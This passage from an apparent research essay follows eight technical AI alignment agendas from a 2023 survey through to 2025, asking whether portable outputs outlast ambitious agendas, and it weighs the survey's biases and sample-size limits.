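The ranking could be evidence that portability matters in every science, since biologists who disagree about other things can use the same method to measure protein. But it could equally reflect how often people need a method. Thousands of laboratories measure protein every day, and a portable method for a rare problem would get few citations.

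Citations also undercount theories. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed out that the most successful ideas become so familiar that people stop citing their source. Engineers use Newton's mechanics without citing Newton. Alignment has small examples, such as engineers who say "situational awareness" without knowing where the term came from.

But Newton's and Darwin's theories survived as wholes, and no proposed full solution to alignment has done so, cited or not. Citation habits can therefore explain why a steering paper collects more references than a paper on amplification, but not why nobody yet relies on a complete alignment solution. The simplest explanations for that are still that the solutions need too many premises or too much time, or that they are wrong.

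### Eight agendas from 2023

Starting from an old list and looking up every entry that a fixed rule selects reduces the bias toward memorable cases. Since 2023 a small group has published an annual list of current agendas in technical AI safety. The 2023 edition has about 55 entries, each with a rough number of full-time researchers, recent outputs and a "theory of change", which explains how the work is supposed to make AI safer.

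The rule includes every agenda that the 2023 list files under end-to-end solutions, plus every other agenda whose theory of change uses the word "solve" or "solving" about inner or outer alignment. Outer alignment means giving a system a training goal that matches what people want, and inner alignment means making sure that the trained system pursues that goal. The rule selects agendas by their ambition, regardless of what became of them. It narrowly excludes an entry on imitation learning, which names outer alignment as an aim without using either word.

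It yields eight. Five are filed as end-to-end solutions:

- The learning-theoretic agenda, led by Vanessa Kosoy.
- The Open Agency Architecture, in which AI helps build a detailed simulation of the world, people say which futures they prefer, and a program checks mathematically that the AI's plans respect this.
- Provably safe systems, in which an AI has to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe.
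- Cognitive emulation, a plan by the company Conjecture to build AI that reasons only in ways people do.
- Question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), an attempt by Tamsin Leake to write down a goal entirely in mathematics, so that no AI has to interpret human concepts.

The other three promise to solve inner or outer alignment:

- Concept-based interpretability, which tries to read a model's objectives from its activations without reverse-engineering the whole network.
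- OpenAI's Superalignment.
- Boundaries, an attempt to formalise the separation between an agent and its surroundings as one part of morality.

An output counts as used by outsiders only if people who do not share the agenda's core bet have built on it in their research.

| Agenda | Researchers in 2023 | State in 2025 | Output by the end of 2023 | Outside use since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2 | Alive, same name, 3 researchers | Theorems | None listed |
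| Open Agency Architecture | 5 | Merged into "Guaranteed-Safe AI" | A plan that several teams were working out | None listed |
| Provably safe systems | 1 | Merged into "Guaranteed-Safe AI" | A published plan | None listed |
| Cognitive emulation | 11 | Renamed, active, no public output that year | None listed | None listed |
| QACI | 3 | No entry | A statement of the agenda | None listed |
| Concept-based interpretability | Not given | Alive, much larger, smaller aim | Two pieces on finding a model's objectives | No clear case |
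| Superalignment | 30 | Disbanded in 2024, no named successor | Weak-to-strong generalization | Yes |
| Boundaries | 1 | No entry | Problem statements | None listed |

Five of the eight agendas were still active in some form two years later. That is more than one would expect if ambitious agendas usually ended quickly and only their tools stayed in use. The two plans based on proofs merged, as hoped in the 2023 list, and Arb Research estimates that between 10 and 100 people now work on the combined agenda. The combined agenda's description of a gatekeeper that allows only provably safe actions is almost unchanged from the older plan.

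The cognitive emulation agenda became "Cognitive Software". *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists a programming framework called Tactics among the agenda's outputs and describes emulating human reasoning as its last step. In 2025 Arb Research classed the agenda as active but knew of no public technical output from it.

Concept-based interpretability kept its name but adopted more modest goals. In 2023 its theory of change was to build tools that reveal a model's objectives and so solve inner alignment. A year later *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* kept the wording but changed the ending to "thereby enabling model editing and monitoring". By 2025 the term covered a whole category of work, and 50 to 100 people were using directions in a model's activations to audit and monitor it. None of the five researchers named in the 2023 entry appears in the 2025 entry on monitoring.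 This resembles the change of strategy at Google DeepMind, where a team also stopped pursuing a complete solution and turned to useful detectors. Most of the tools, including linear probes, were older than the agenda, so it is hard to say that the agenda's outputs outlasted it.

Five of the eight agendas had produced only plans, problem statements or nothing public by the end of 2023. They had hardly anything that others could use separately, so there was little that could outlast them. That may be the most useful result of the test. Ambitious agendas often begin with a plan, which is of little use to people who reject it.

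Superalignment fits the claim about portability best. OpenAI disbanded the team and Arb Research found no named successor, but weak-to-strong generalization has its own entry, with two to 20 researchers. The three researchers named there did not lead Superalignment. The learning-theoretic agenda counts against the claim. Outsiders can check its theorems without accepting its plan, so the theorems are at least partly portable, but there is no sign of outsiders using them. The theorems rest on a new theory of uncertainty that takes a long time to learn, which fits the explanation that results spread less when they are hard to adopt.

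Of the eight agendas, only superalignment and the learning-theoretic agenda had an output that looked portable in 2023. One of those two outputs found outside users, and none of the other six agendas has a clear case of this. If portability made no difference, the single success would still be one of the two portable outputs 25% of the time (2 in 8), so this result is only weak evidence that portability matters.

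Shard theory would have improved the score, but the rule excludes it. The 2023 list had four people on shard theory and about 20 on activation engineering. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* relabelled the theory "(Descendents of) shard theory" and called it more of an empirical machine learning agenda. In 2025 it had no entry, only a cross-reference under work on the character of chatbots, while activation engineering had 20 to 100 people. This is a clear example of a method outlasting a theory, but adding shard theory now would mean choosing an agenda because of its outcome, which the rule is meant to prevent. The rule isn't entirely free of hindsight either, since anyone devising one in 2026 already knows what happened to Superalignment.

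### What the annual lists miss

The surveys record which agendas people are working on, which is only loosely connected to which outputs people use. Arb Research concentrates on papers and blog posts and mostly leaves out private documents, chat servers and code repositories, where one would look for use of a tool. An engineer who runs a steering library every day but publishes nothing would not be counted.

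The lists also favour legible work. Arb Research tries to include early and obscure projects but admits that "in general we fail and mostly capture legible work on legible problems". Someone might be using QACI's mathematics or the boundaries formalism in a notebook, and the survey would miss it. This biases the test towards the conclusion that legible outputs last. The survey may also undercount product use, because it relies on public information and companies publish only part of what they do.

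An agenda's absence from a later list does not show that it ended. Arb Research warns that leaving out a paper or a researcher is not strong evidence about their relevance. In 2025 it reorganised its categories to depend less on charismatic leaders and more on the type of solution. That would tend to remove agendas known by one person's name or vocabulary, such as QACI, even if that person were still working on them. Arb's survey sets out to track what didn't work, but its "graveyard" of agendas known to be inactive has only two entries, and neither is QACI or boundaries.

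The test also leaves out agendas that had died by 2023, because that year's edition included only work that at least one person had recently been doing. Iterated amplification, for example, has no entry of its own, although RLHF came out of the same plan.

The survey also contains errors. The surveyors spent about one hour on each entry in 2024 and two in 2025, and they are not specialists in most of the topics. After the 2025 edition appeared, someone from AE Studio pointed out that the titles listed for AE Studio's three papers did not exist, though the links led to real work. The commenter suspected that a language model had made up the titles, and Arb Research's list now has the right ones. Paper counts are also hard to compare between years. The survey had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, partly because the field grew and partly because the surveyors searched harder.

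Even with perfect records, eight agendas would be too few. Five survivors out of eight gives a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 91% for the true two-year survival rate. A study would need nearly 40 portable outputs and nearly 40 others to have a good chance of detecting a large effect, such as half of the portable outputs finding outside users and only a fifth of the others. The whole 2023 list could not supply that many if each entry counted once, and several of its entries are labs or loose collections of work.
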